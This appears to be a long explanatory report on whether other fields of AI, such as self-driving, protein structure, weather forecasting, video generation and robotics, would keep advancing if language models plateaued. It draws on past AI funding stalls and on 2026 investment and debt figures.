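*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines how Waymo's driving models improve with scale. The network received five seconds of history, covering the movements of nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. It then predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. It produced motion tokens, each representing a small change in position, one after another, much as a language model produces words. It contained no language model and was not trained on text.

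The researchers trained 84 networks with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters on about 500,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers (a more detailed count in the paper gives 447,000). Prediction loss fell as a power law in computing power. The best model size N and the best number of training examples D grew with computing power C as follows:

N ∝ C^0.63

D ∝ C^0.44

On a logarithmic scale, model size should therefore grow roughly 1.5 times as fast as the data. Ten times the computing power calls for about 4.3 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as many examples.

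For the same computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving requires less stored knowledge and more spatial reasoning. If so, a language model's growing knowledge of law or chemistry would do little to improve driving. A small model is also useful because it can respond quickly on the car's own computer.

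Models with lower loss also drove better. The researchers trained the models briefly to follow a route, then tested them in 30-second simulated scenes. A model failed if it caused a collision or if it travelled a much longer or shorter distance than a human driver had. Failures fell as computing power grew, although the researchers caution that they tested too narrow a range to establish a power law. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found that simulated driving improved with more training data, roughly following a power law.

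Driving data is much easier to collect than recordings of robot hands. The study's recordings covered 5.6 million miles, which Waymo's fleet now drives in about ten days. The cars also record other road users. When Baniodeh and colleagues left the Waymo car's own movements out of the training data, the model still learned to predict them, and ten miles of other road users' movements improved its predictions as much as two to three miles of the Waymo car's own driving. These observations all came from Waymo's sensors, so ordinary traffic video might be less useful.

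The loss curve fitted much better with a floor, and the largest models may already have been close to it. The floor could reflect how unpredictable people are. It could also come from the limited data, overlapping training examples or the simplified description of each scene, all of which Waymo could improve. Even if the floor on prediction is real, driving could still become safer, because a car can slow down in case a cyclist turns without knowing whether the cyclist will.

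Language models have since become a small part of Waymo's system. In December 2025, the company described a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, that helps its cars interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. If language models plateaued, this part would stop benefiting from new versions of Gemini, but the rest of the system could keep learning from driving. Public resistance could affect Waymo more than a plateau would. Infobae reports that some of the largest US cities remain reluctant to allow Waymo because of traffic disruption and possible job losses.

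### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, presented in 2020, predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids. It first finds related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one often has to make up for a change at the other. The network uses these patterns to estimate which parts are close together, then calculates a position for each atom. During training, a program compares the predicted shape with one scientists measured in a laboratory.

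AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that researchers have been adding to since 1971. Its developers also had it predict the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins and trained it further on its most confident predictions. This synthetic data was reliable enough to be useful because the model had already learned from measured structures. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also covers DNA, RNA and drug molecules, and it still relies mainly on the archive.

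The archive grows slowly because measuring a structure can take months or years of work with X-rays or electron microscopes. It now holds about a quarter of a million structures, and scientists add roughly 15,000 a year, so doubling it at that rate would take about 17 years. New entries are often closely related to old ones, and proteins that are hard to measure remain scarce. Drug companies hold many unpublished structures of proteins bound to possible drugs, which could help if the companies agreed to share them.

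AlphaFold does not depend on language models, so a plateau in text prediction would not affect its accuracy. Some competing systems use protein language models, but these are trained on amino acid sequences rather than English. Meta's ESM-2 was trained to fill in missing amino acids in tens of millions of sequences, which are far more plentiful than known protein structures because DNA sequencing is cheap. Meta's ESMFold uses ESM-2 to predict structures without looking up related proteins, which makes it faster than AlphaFold 2 but somewhat less accurate.

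Protein language models may have plateaued. Pascal Notin, who helped create the ProteinGym benchmark, argued in 2025 that the models stopped getting better at predicting the effects of mutations once they had a few billion parameters. A likely reason is that the sequences that survive in nature reflect both evolutionary history and how well a protein works. That limit would come from the training data, so progress in language models for text neither caused it nor would remove it.

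### Cell models built on language models

C2S-Scale, a 2025 model by Google and Yale University, depends on language models much more directly, because it starts from Gemma, Google's family of open language models. The researchers take measurements of how active each of roughly 20,000 genes is in a single cell and turn them into a "cell sentence", a list of gene names with the most active first. They then train Gemma on these lists together with biological text. The resulting model can answer questions about a cell or predict how a drug would change it.

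The researchers used C2S-Scale to search for drugs that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. C2S-Scale identified silmitasertib, a drug that biologists had not previously linked to this effect. In laboratory tests on human cells, silmitasertib combined with a low dose of the immune signal interferon made the cells display about 50% more of the molecules that immune cells detect. This suggests that the method can produce useful ideas, but one success in cell cultures doesn't show how often its suggestions are right.

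A better language model could help by bringing more knowledge of published biology, but it could not supply the results of experiments that nobody has done. With 20,000 genes there are about 200 million possible pairs to switch off, and laboratories have tested only a tiny fraction of them. In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested several large cell models on experiments that changed two genes at once. None predicted the result better than adding up the effects of changing each gene alone. These models were trained mostly on gene activity and did not build on a general language model, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage for C2S-Scale, but it suggests that scarce experimental data is the main limit.

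### How an AI model forecasts the weather

A conventional weather forecast starts with an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere, called an analysis. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces one by combining measurements from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast, as its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains. A supercomputer then uses the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change.

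Most AI weather models learn from reanalysis, a record of past weather made by applying the same method to decades of old measurements. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, gives temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at points all over the globe and at many heights. In a typical design, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and six hours earlier, then predicts the state six hours later. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its predictions and the reanalysis. To forecast ten days ahead, the network starts from today's analysis and makes 40 predictions in a row, using each one as input for the next.

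Models that learn only to reduce average error tend to blur the weather. Suppose a storm will bring 100 km/h winds to one of two towns, each equally likely, and leave the other calm. A forecast that picks one town is right half the time and 100 km/h off in both towns the other half, for a mean squared error of 5,000. Predicting 50 km/h in both towns reduces this to 2,500, although that outcome is impossible. The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* describes a remedy that the British weather service developed with the Alan Turing Institute. The two organisations trained their FastNet model to preserve the right amount of energy in weather patterns of every size, from small storms to whole weather systems, which keeps fronts and storm centres sharp.

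### Skill against conventional forecasts

Weather services now find AI models about as accurate as their physics-based models, and often more so. The Met Office says the AI model FastNet is comparable in accuracy to its Global Model, and more accurate on some measures. When ECMWF put its AI model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025, it reported gains of up to 20% on some measures over its physics-based model.

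Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that new AI models from NOAA, the US weather agency, may extend the useful range of forecasts by up to 18 to 24 hours. Conventional forecasts have gained roughly one day of range per decade, so that would equal up to ten years of ordinary progress. One of the new models produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing power NOAA's conventional model needs, not counting training. The agency is still working on its hurricane forecasts.

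Semafor's *AI weather startup outperforms official forecasts* reports a much larger gain, with WindBorne Systems' five-day forecasts as accurate as the one-day forecasts of leading physics models. By the same measure, that would be about 40 years of progress. Until a weather service confirms the result more broadly, it is best treated as a claim about particular measurements.

AI models are also producing more kinds of forecast. Qubit's *Jelentősen javul a középtávú időjárás-előrejelzés néhány új fejlesztésnek köszönhetően* (2026) reports that ECMWF's May 2026 upgrade added its first AI forecasts of waves and snow cover. In December, Snell's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

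### Where weather models could stop improving

None of these forecasts needs a language model. ECMWF is exploring AI agents, but *From question to forecast* (Modigliani, Pidduck and Quintino, 2026) describes their job as helping people find and use weather data. The forecasting models do depend on conventional, physics-based systems. NOAA's Daryl Kleist credits much of the AI models' skill to their training on analyses, which came mainly from conventional models. ECMWF's *Building shared foundations for machine-learned weather prediction* notes that operational AI systems still rely on conventional methods to estimate each forecast's starting conditions.

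ECMWF's experimental AI-DOP is meant to remove this dependence by predicting directly from observations, and in November 2026 ECMWF was bringing it into real-time use. Even if it works well, it will still need data from satellites, weather stations and balloons. Semafor notes that the United States has been cutting funding for its National Weather Service, which could harm forecasts more than a language model plateau would.

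The number of historical examples is also limited. Forty years of weather at six-hour intervals gives about 58,000 states of the atmosphere. Each contains millions of numbers, but consecutive states are very similar and severe storms are rare. Finally, the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that tiny errors in the starting state grow until they spoil the forecast. Meteorologists generally think that the weather on a particular day can't be predicted more than about two weeks ahead. Six-week forecasts avoid this limit only partly, by predicting averages such as whether a week will be warmer than usual.

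### Video generation and interactive simulation

Most leading video generators use a transformer, the network design behind language models. A program compresses each training clip and cuts it into patches, each covering part of the picture over a few frames. The network learns to turn noise into video, guided by a written description, much as a robot's action expert turns noise into movements. Interactive simulators such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released in 2025, produce each frame in response to the user's latest movement. Genie 3 could keep a scene consistent for a few minutes.

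Video generators have closer ties to language models than weather models do. Google and OpenAI have developed both video generators and language models, which run on the same types of chip. Vision-language models write captions for the training clips, and a language model often expands a user's short request into a detailed description. Better language models could help video generators follow complicated instructions, but existing models already do well at captioning a clip of a dog on a beach.

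Video models also improve with scale. Baniodeh and colleagues describe a 2023 project that trained a driving-video model on 4,700 hours of recordings and found that its videos improved as computing power grew about 10,000-fold. Video quality is harder to measure than the accuracy of a weather forecast, because many videos can be good answers to the same request. A common score, the Fréchet video distance, uses a network to turn real and generated clips into lists of numbers and compares the two groups statistically. A low score means that the generated clips resemble real ones overall, but they can still contain physical errors, such as a cup passing through a table.

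Websites that rank video models ask people to choose the better of two videos and convert the votes into chess-style ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of comparisons. But viewers may favor attractive pictures over correct physics. Physics-IQ, a test that Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues published in January 2025, gave models the start of real experiments and compared their continuations with what actually happened. A score of 100 meant matching reality as closely as a second recording of the same event would. The best model scored about 30. OpenAI's Sora scored 10, although its videos were the hardest to tell from real ones. These scores are too old to describe current models, but they show why realistic appearance alone is a poor measure of how well a model simulates the world.

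A simulator for training robots or cars has to respond correctly to their actions. *Physical AI* therefore separates tests of a world model's predictions from tests of whether it helps a system make decisions. In February 2026, Waymo announced a driving simulator based on Genie 3 that can create situations its cars have rarely or never met. So progress in video could help self-driving cars handle rare events even if language models stopped improving.

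The computation needed for long videos is a likely limit. A minute of video at 24 frames per second, with 100 patches per frame, contains 144,000 patches. A standard transformer compares every patch with every other, which takes about 21 billion comparisons in each layer. A two-minute video takes four times as many. Developers can reduce the computation by compressing the video further or ignoring distant frames, but the model may then lose details such as what was behind a door. An interactive simulator also has to learn which action caused each change, and ordinary video rarely records that.

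### How much each area depends on language models

This ranking is a judgement based on the evidence above. It concerns continuing gains in language models, not the use of existing ones. Robots that handle objects are included for comparison.

| Area, from most to least dependent | Role of language models | Likeliest limit of its own | Dependence on further gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell models built on language models | Starting point for training | Too few experiments that change genes or apply drugs | Moderate, but uncertain |
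| Robots that handle objects | Understanding instructions, planning, writing programs | Varied recordings and reliability | Low to moderate, and probably rising |
| Video and interactive simulation | Captions and detailed prompts | Cost of long videos, recordings of actions | Low to moderate |
| Self-driving cars | Help with rare scenes | Rare events, permission to operate | Low |
| Protein structure | None in AlphaFold | Slow growth in measured structures | Very low |
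| Weather | None in the forecast itself | Observations, chaos | Very low |

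## Earlier cases in which one part of AI stalled

A protein model can keep improving without better language models, but its developers still need money and staff. If language models disappointed investors and governments, other kinds of AI might lose funding just because they are also called AI. Parts of AI have stalled before, with very different effects on the rest of the field.

### British AI after the Lighthill report of 1973

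In the early 1970s, the University of Edinburgh was Britain's leading centre for AI, and Donald Michie's group there worked on robots. *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007) describes the group's Freddy II, a robot that could assemble objects from a heap of parts. The Science Research Council, the public body that funded much of this work, asked Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside AI, to review the field. The council published his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

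Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or assembling products in factories. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and mind. Category B, "Building Robots", was meant to connect the two. He thought that A and C had made respectable progress, though less than researchers had promised, and that B was failing. He blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion. A robot that can choose among ten actions at each step has a million possible six-step plans and a trillion twelve-step plans, so a faster computer hardly helps.

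Category B covered much more than robots. Michie pointed out in his reply that Lighthill put computer chess in B and parcel-packing robots in A. B included nearly any experimental program without an obvious use in industry or brain science, so criticism of robots became criticism of most basic research. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that B should stand for "basic", and that the other two categories could hardly flourish without it.

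Technical disappointment was only one cause of the cuts. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council steered Lighthill before he wrote his supposedly independent report. Howe, who worked at Edinburgh, says the council had learned of bitter disagreements among the senior staff there. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the council wanted to justify withdrawing its money from Michie's laboratory.

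*Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) reports that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. In 1974, Edinburgh reorganised its AI groups and moved Michie into a separate unit. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had sided with Lighthill, left for Sussex. *Contemporary Cybernetics*, summarising an official evaluation, says that by the early 1980s Britain had very few AI scientists and probably only one university department able to do the research and development it wanted.

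Some of the work survived. David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a programming language that strongly influenced Japan's large computing programme of the 1980s, and Alan Bundy worked on automated mathematical reasoning. Longuet-Higgins did important work on computer vision at Sussex. He had coined "cognitive science" in his reply to Lighthill and preferred that term to "AI" for his research.

Public funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, which covered information technology in general. Its estimated cost was £350 million over five years (Hansard, 1983), and the government's share was around £200 million (Hansard, 1984). AI researchers called their part of it "Intelligent Knowledge Based Systems", partly to avoid the stigma of Lighthill's review, according to Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018). Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to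 15.

Historians disagree about how far the damage spread. Bundy (2019), in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, remembers a drastic loss of funding across the world, and Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates a first "winter" from 1974 to 1980. Haigh found that membership of the main American AI society, SIGART, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Leading American laboratories faced stricter funding rules, but Haigh links these to a law that limited the Pentagon's research agency to military work. Membership reflects interest rather than funding, so some laboratories may well have suffered while the field grew. But Michie estimated that the American effort was at least 20 times the size of the British one, so a report about Britain is unlikely to have caused a worldwide collapse.

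### Expert systems and Lisp computers from 1987

An expert system is a program that applies rules its developers have collected from specialists. The best-known example, XCON, checked orders for the computer maker DEC and worked out which parts each machine needed. Its first version had 480 rules. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, reports DEC's claim that XCON and a related system saved over $40 million a year.

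Investors rushed to fund similar products. Two companies spun out of MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the language used to write much of this software. In 1983, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a large programme to apply AI to military systems, including a self-driving land vehicle.

Expert systems proved expensive to maintain. Whenever DEC introduced a new computer, someone had to add rules and check that they didn't conflict with the old ones. By 1989, the company had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. If each cost $150,000 a year, the total would be about $9 million. DEC could justify that with savings of $40 million, but most customers could not. Meanwhile, cheaper general-purpose workstations had become fast enough to run Lisp, which hurt the makers of Lisp computers. Lisp Machines, one of the two MIT companies, went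 bankrupt in 1987.

At the end of that year, DARPA abandoned its land vehicle, and the agency's leaders later turned from AI to high-performance computing. Yet speech recognition, part of the same programme, had been going well. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Research grants became harder to get, which affected students and junior researchers most, but Haigh found no sign that established academics left AI in large numbers or that universities dropped their AI courses.

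Speech recognition improved because researchers at IBM had stopped trying to write down the rules of language. Fred Jelinek's group used statistics about which words tend to follow others, drawing on a collection of legal documents with 100 million words. The principle can be written as:

score of a word = (how well it fits the sound) × (how likely it is after the previous words)

Suppose a recording fits "caught" slightly better than "court", by 0.5 to 0.4. After the words "the supreme", "court" might have a probability of 0.6 and "caught" only 0.0001. Multiplying gives scores of 0.24 for "court" and 0.00005 for "caught", so the program chooses correctly without any information about what a court is. In 1984, IBM's system could handle 5,000 words, but a mainframe took a whole night to process one sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary computers could transcribe continuous speech. The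 second factor in the formula is a simple language model, so one predecessor of today's language models survived the collapse of the 1980s.

Neural networks also advanced. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way of training networks with several layers. Researchers at Bell Labs used it to read handwritten digits, although Lighthill had written that recognising handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach". By 1996 their technology was in commercial machines for reading bank cheques.

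IBM did not regard its speech research as AI, and many people working on neural networks described their field as pattern recognition or machine learning. Some makers of rule-based software dropped the AI label and sold their products as "business logic". The AI researcher Drew McDermott had foreseen this in 1984, when he described a future crash in which "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else".

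### Game-playing reinforcement learning after 2019

Between 2016 and 2019, reinforcement learning systems had a series of famous successes at games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and that October DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players at StarCraft II.

These methods were hard to use outside games. OpenAI Five practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years in ten months, which was possible only because it played in a fast simulation with a clear winner, but it could handle only 17 of the game's 117 characters. OpenAI also trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's Cube, but the real hand solved the hardest scrambles in only about 20% of attempts. GPT-3, released in 2020, could attempt a far wider range of tasks after training mostly on text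 that people had already written.

The stall was mainly in support for the idea that games were the best route to general AI. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a standard test but attracted much less attention than GPT-3. OpenAI disbanded its robotics team that October, and OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba later blamed a lack of data.

The field kept its funding. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. DeepMind lost £477 million that year, but its parent company, Alphabet, continued to support it and wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. Many researchers moved to language models. Jakub Pachocki, who had helped lead OpenAI Five, went on to lead the development of GPT-4, and Jerry Tworek went from working on the robot hand to working on o1.

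Researchers who moved from games to language models brought reinforcement learning with them. In 2022, OpenAI described InstructGPT, a language model trained to produce answers that people preferred. Its training used proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the model can change in each update. OpenAI had used the same algorithm to train its game-playing system, OpenAI Five. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Reinforcement learning later became central to reasoning models. Game-playing research had produced a tool that became much more useful once language models could make sensible first attempts, although the research had looked like a dead end to some observers in 2020.

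### From adversarial networks to diffusion

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, were the leading method for creating realistic images from about 2014 to 2020. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns random numbers z into a picture, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that a picture x is real. They train against each other on the quantity

V = average of log D(x) over real pictures + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones

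The discriminator tries to raise V by telling real pictures from generated ones, while the generator tries to lower it by fooling the discriminator.

This contest is hard to keep stable. Suppose half of the real pictures show cats and half show dogs, but the generator has learned to draw only cats. Even if its cats are perfect, cats are twice as common among generated pictures as among real ones, so the discriminator's best estimate of the probability that a cat picture is real is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. Since any dog picture must be real, the generator can respond by switching entirely to dogs. The discriminator then learns to rate dog pictures as probably fake, and the two may repeat this cycle without the generator ever learning to draw both.

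Diffusion models, which are also used in video generators, avoid the contest between a GAN's two networks because they train a single network to turn noise into pictures. Every picture of a dog in the training data counts towards that network's error, so a network that ignored dogs would score badly. In 2021, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI compared their diffusion model with BigGAN-deep, one of the best GANs. For pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, the diffusion model had a Fréchet inception distance of 4.59 and the GAN had one of 6.95. This measure is the still-picture counterpart of the Fréchet video distance, and lower is better.

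GANs had not necessarily reached their limit. Diffusion models were slow because they removed noise in many steps, while a GAN needed only one step. In 2023, researchers introduced GigaGAN, which could generate a 512-by-512-pixel image in 0.13 seconds. A version of Stable Diffusion took 2.9 seconds and had a slightly worse Fréchet score. Much of the apparent plateau in GANs may therefore have occurred because researchers stopped working on them. Developers also returned to adversarial training to make diffusion models faster, much as they had returned to reinforcement learning to make language models more useful.

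Money and people moved to the new method in this case too. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, raised $101 million in October 2022. The Nvidia researchers who created StyleGAN, a leading GAN for faces, published an influential study of diffusion models the same year. Customers wanted good pictures and had little reason to care which method produced them.

### Whether progress and funding moved together

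Technical progress continued elsewhere in all four cases, though sometimes slowly. Neural networks could already read digits in the 1990s but remained marginal until the 2010s. More funding might have revived them sooner, but they also needed faster chips and more data. The fall of expert systems directly hurt the makers of Lisp computers because they sold to the same customers. An area was safest when it had its own methods, data and users, as IBM's speech research did.

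The evidence that funding for different areas of AI falls together is more mixed. The clearest example is Britain in 1973, when the council cut basic research on language and problem solving along with robots. DARPA's retreat is a partial example, because the agency turned away from AI even though its speech recognition work was succeeding. Researchers often changed the name of their work, evidently because they believed the name affected funding.

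But funders have also abandoned one area of AI while supporting others. In the United States, most funding for machine translation ended after a damning official review in 1966, while AI laboratories continued to receive generous military funding. Self-driving car companies lost many of their backers between 2018 and 2023 as investment in language models grew. The declines of game-playing research and GANs did even less damage to the rest of the field, because more exciting kinds of AI had appeared.

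A plausible explanation is that funding falls across AI when funders identify the stalled part with the whole field. Funders saw expert systems that way in the 1980s, but never machine translation or GANs. Today, language models are closer to that position than any other kind of AI. Haigh observes that the term "artificial intelligence" has recently come to refer mainly to deep learning and generative systems. If so, a language model plateau with no obvious successor would most resemble the decline of expert systems in 1987. If another method quickly overtook language models, the move from GANs to diffusion would be the better comparison.

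### How far these cases support a forecast

Four cases would prove little even if they were a random sample. If other areas kept advancing after only 47% of stalls, four randomly chosen cases would all show continued progress about one time in twenty. Only two of the cases involved a broad loss of funding, so they are even weaker evidence of how often cuts spread. With two cases, the rate that gives the same one-in-twenty chance is 22%.

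These earlier cases aren't a random sample. Historians write about neural networks and statistical speech recognition because both eventually succeeded. Fewer people remember artificial life, the attempt to reproduce evolution in computer programs, which was fashionable in the early 1990s and then faded as a field. Research that ended for lack of money may have no later success to be remembered for. The cases can show that a stall in one part of AI need not stop the rest, but they can't give a reliable estimate of how likely the rest is to continue.

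The field's finances have also changed. Haigh gives three reasons why early AI depended heavily on a few government agencies: the work was concentrated in a handful of laboratories, it needed large and expensive computers, and it had produced little that companies could sell. The first two apply again to the leading language model developers. The third doesn't, since hundreds of millions of people use their products and private investors have largely replaced research councils. No single official could now cut off most of the field's money after a review as short as Lighthill's, which took him 39 days, according to Agar.

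Private money and working products did not prevent the collapse of expert systems. Haigh contrasts them with relational databases, which also grew out of research laboratories and start-ups in that period. Databases became standard in almost every large company, while expert systems needed scarce specialists to keep them working. Language models look more like databases in this respect, because customers can use them without writing rules. A model that stopped improving would still answer questions and write code, so many customers would probably keep paying for it.

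Lighthill expected research to gain prestige and support when it had close links to a practical use. If he was right, weather services would keep funding AI forecasts that work, and passengers would keep paying for driverless taxis, even if language models stalled. Companies developing general household robots would be more likely to lose funding, since most still depend on investors who believe in what AI will be able to do later.

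## What a plateau would do to investment and public attention

If language models plateaued, investors might pull their money out of everything called AI, or they might move some of it from language models to robots. Which is more likely depends on who pays for AI now and what they expect in return.

### Where the money is

Most of the money goes into data centres. In October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest $720–740 billion that year, according to calculations from their published guidance in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon planned to invest $220 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

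Their businesses barely bring in enough cash to cover this. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* reports that they invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while their operations generated $498 billion in cash. In the same months of 2025, they had $144 billion left over after investing. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they took in during the third quarter, and only Microsoft had cash to spare.

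So these four companies borrow. Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* reports that they and Oracle sold over $370 billion of bonds by early November, about a fifth of the bonds that financially sound American companies had issued that year. Estimates of total AI debt are higher because they include more borrowers. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) also cites a Federal Reserve measure of over $680 billion.

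The best-known language model companies spend far more than they earn, or spend heavily on work that brings in no revenue. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* cites a report that OpenAI could use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 on revenue of $35 billion, which would mean spending roughly $2.30 for every dollar it earns. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, of which only 27% went to serving paying customers. The rest paid for training, research and free users, among other things.

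Robotics attracts much less investment, though estimates of the gap vary. The often-cited figure of $40.7 billion for 2025 comes from *Model behavior* (2026), a newsletter from the market research firm CB Insights. AI Info Trend's summary in *How AI Took Over 2025 VC* suggests that this includes $14.8 billion for Scale AI, a company that mainly prepares training data and sold a large stake to Meta. Without that deal, the CB Insights total would be about $26 billion, close to PitchBook's. The consultancy Mind the Bridge also counts the Scale AI deal in its 2025 report *Physical AI*.

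| Source of the count | Robotics funding in 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CB Insights | $40.7 billion | Robotics, apparently including Scale AI |
| PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* | $27.6 billion | 1,009 venture capital deals |
| F-Prime's *State of Robotics* (2026) | $20.4 billion | American, European and Israeli companies |
| McKinsey, cited in Minfin's *Кінець шоу з гуманоїдами* (2026) | about $9 billion | General-purpose robots only |

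Funding has grown quickly since. McKinsey puts investment in general-purpose robotics at about $21 billion for the first eight months of 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. Prosus Ventures (2026), which invests in the field, counts $55 billion for robotics as a whole by August and expects $89 billion by the end of the year. Companies building world models are raising money too. In August, Reporter.gr, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that General Intuition was completing a round that could value it at over $6 billion, and that the London start-up Emulate was in talks to raise more than $500 million. General Intuition trains models on millions of hours of video game play and uses them to steer robots. One investor in the field compared its maturity to that of GPT-2.

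Most of this money comes from a small number of very large deals. F-Prime finds that all the growth in robotics funding over the previous two years came from rounds of $50 million or more, while smaller rounds stayed flat. In AI as a whole, deals above $100 million made up about 73% of venture investment, according to OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). Robotics funding could therefore fall sharply if only a few dozen investors changed their minds.

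### How losses could spread to robotics

A plateau might not hurt AI shares at first. In late 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next models by at least six weeks, citing safety. Világgazdaság argued that this could please shareholders, because the company would spend less on training and focus on earning money from its existing models. The argument works for a short pause, but in a long plateau, competitors and makers of free models would catch up. Customers could then choose the cheapest of several equally good products, so revenue might hold up while profits disappeared.

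If valuations fell, robot companies would be vulnerable because investors value them partly by analogy with language models. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, was worth $39 billion on paper in May 2026. That was more than Fanuc, the largest maker of industrial robots, which had a market value of about $36 billion and has annual revenue of about $5.5 billion. Activant Capital, an investment firm, says Figure's valuation rests on whether robots' intelligence can scale as language models did. If language models stopped scaling, the analogy would be less persuasive to investors, even though the plateau would not prove anything about robots.

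Losses can also spread through investors. Venture capital funds make their money back by selling companies or listing them on the stock market, and both become difficult when share prices fall. According to F-Prime, robotics funding fell 55%, from $18.9 billion in 2021 to $8.5 billion in 2023, as interest rates rose and technology shares slumped. Self-driving companies accounted for about three quarters of the drop, and they had problems of their own. But funding for language models was growing rapidly by 2023, and that did not protect robotics from a general shortage of risk capital.

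Lenders have already begun to treat AI companies differently from those in other industries. Since the start of 2026, the extra interest they demand on large cloud companies' ten-year bonds, compared with US government bonds, has risen by about half a percentage point, according to *KI-Anleihen* (2026). For sound industrial companies unconnected with AI, it rose by only about 0.2 points. A bond from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and depends heavily on loans, fell to 75% of its face value. A buyer at that price would earn almost 13% a year, a return lenders demand when they fear they won't be repaid.

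This has a limited effect on robot makers because most of the young ones raise money by selling shares, not bonds. Their customers may borrow, though. If a warehouse buys a $400,000 unloading robot with a five-year loan, a rise in the interest rate from 8% to 10% increases the yearly payment from about $100,000 to about $105,500. That 5% increase would put off a few buyers, but it would do far less damage than a halving of investment in the company that designs the robot.

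A slowdown could make borrowing cheaper for companies that have nothing to do with data centres. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Hyperscaler bonds* (2026) says that heavy bond sales by cloud companies may lower the prices of other companies' bonds as well. Lawrence Gillium of LPL Financial, quoted in Mint's *AI debt is hitting record levels at the worst possible time*, expects the gap between sound borrowers to narrow if construction slows, and thinks losses would appear first among the weaker AI borrowers. An established maker of factory robots might therefore gain, but a start-up that investors regard as an AI company would not.

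Some robotics projects also depend on a rich parent company. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft lost about $900 billion of market value in one day at the end of October 2026, after reporting their results. Alphabet, Waymo's main owner, accounted for $500 billion of the loss. Waymo had raised $16 billion earlier that year and doesn't need rescuing, but a parent company short of cash is likely to cut funding first for subsidiaries that lose money.

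That fall in share prices did not visibly frighten robotics investors. In November, Agile Robots and Genesis AI each announced raising $500 million, at valuations of $8.5 billion and $3.5 billion. Investors usually spend months negotiating such deals, so these two are weak evidence of how they would react to a long decline. Investors that month were also worried about the cost of data centres rather than demand for AI services, which remained strong, so a plateau that reduced demand would test robotics funding more severely.

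### What 1% of data centre spending could buy

The opposite possibility is that money moves from language models to robotics, and the sums involved make this look easy. In the spring of 2026, the four largest spenders planned to invest about $725 billion over the year, and that figure was still in the middle of their October guidance. One percent of it is $7.25 billion, or about 18% of the $40.7 billion that CB Insights reports for robotics in 2025. If robotics funding halved, about 2.8% of the four companies' spending would replace the loss.

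| Robotics funding in a year | 1% of $725 billion, compared with it | Share of $725 billion needed to replace a halving |
|---|---|---|
| $27.6 billion (PitchBook, 2025) | 26% | 1.9% |
| $40.7 billion (CB Insights, 2025) | 18% | 2.8% |
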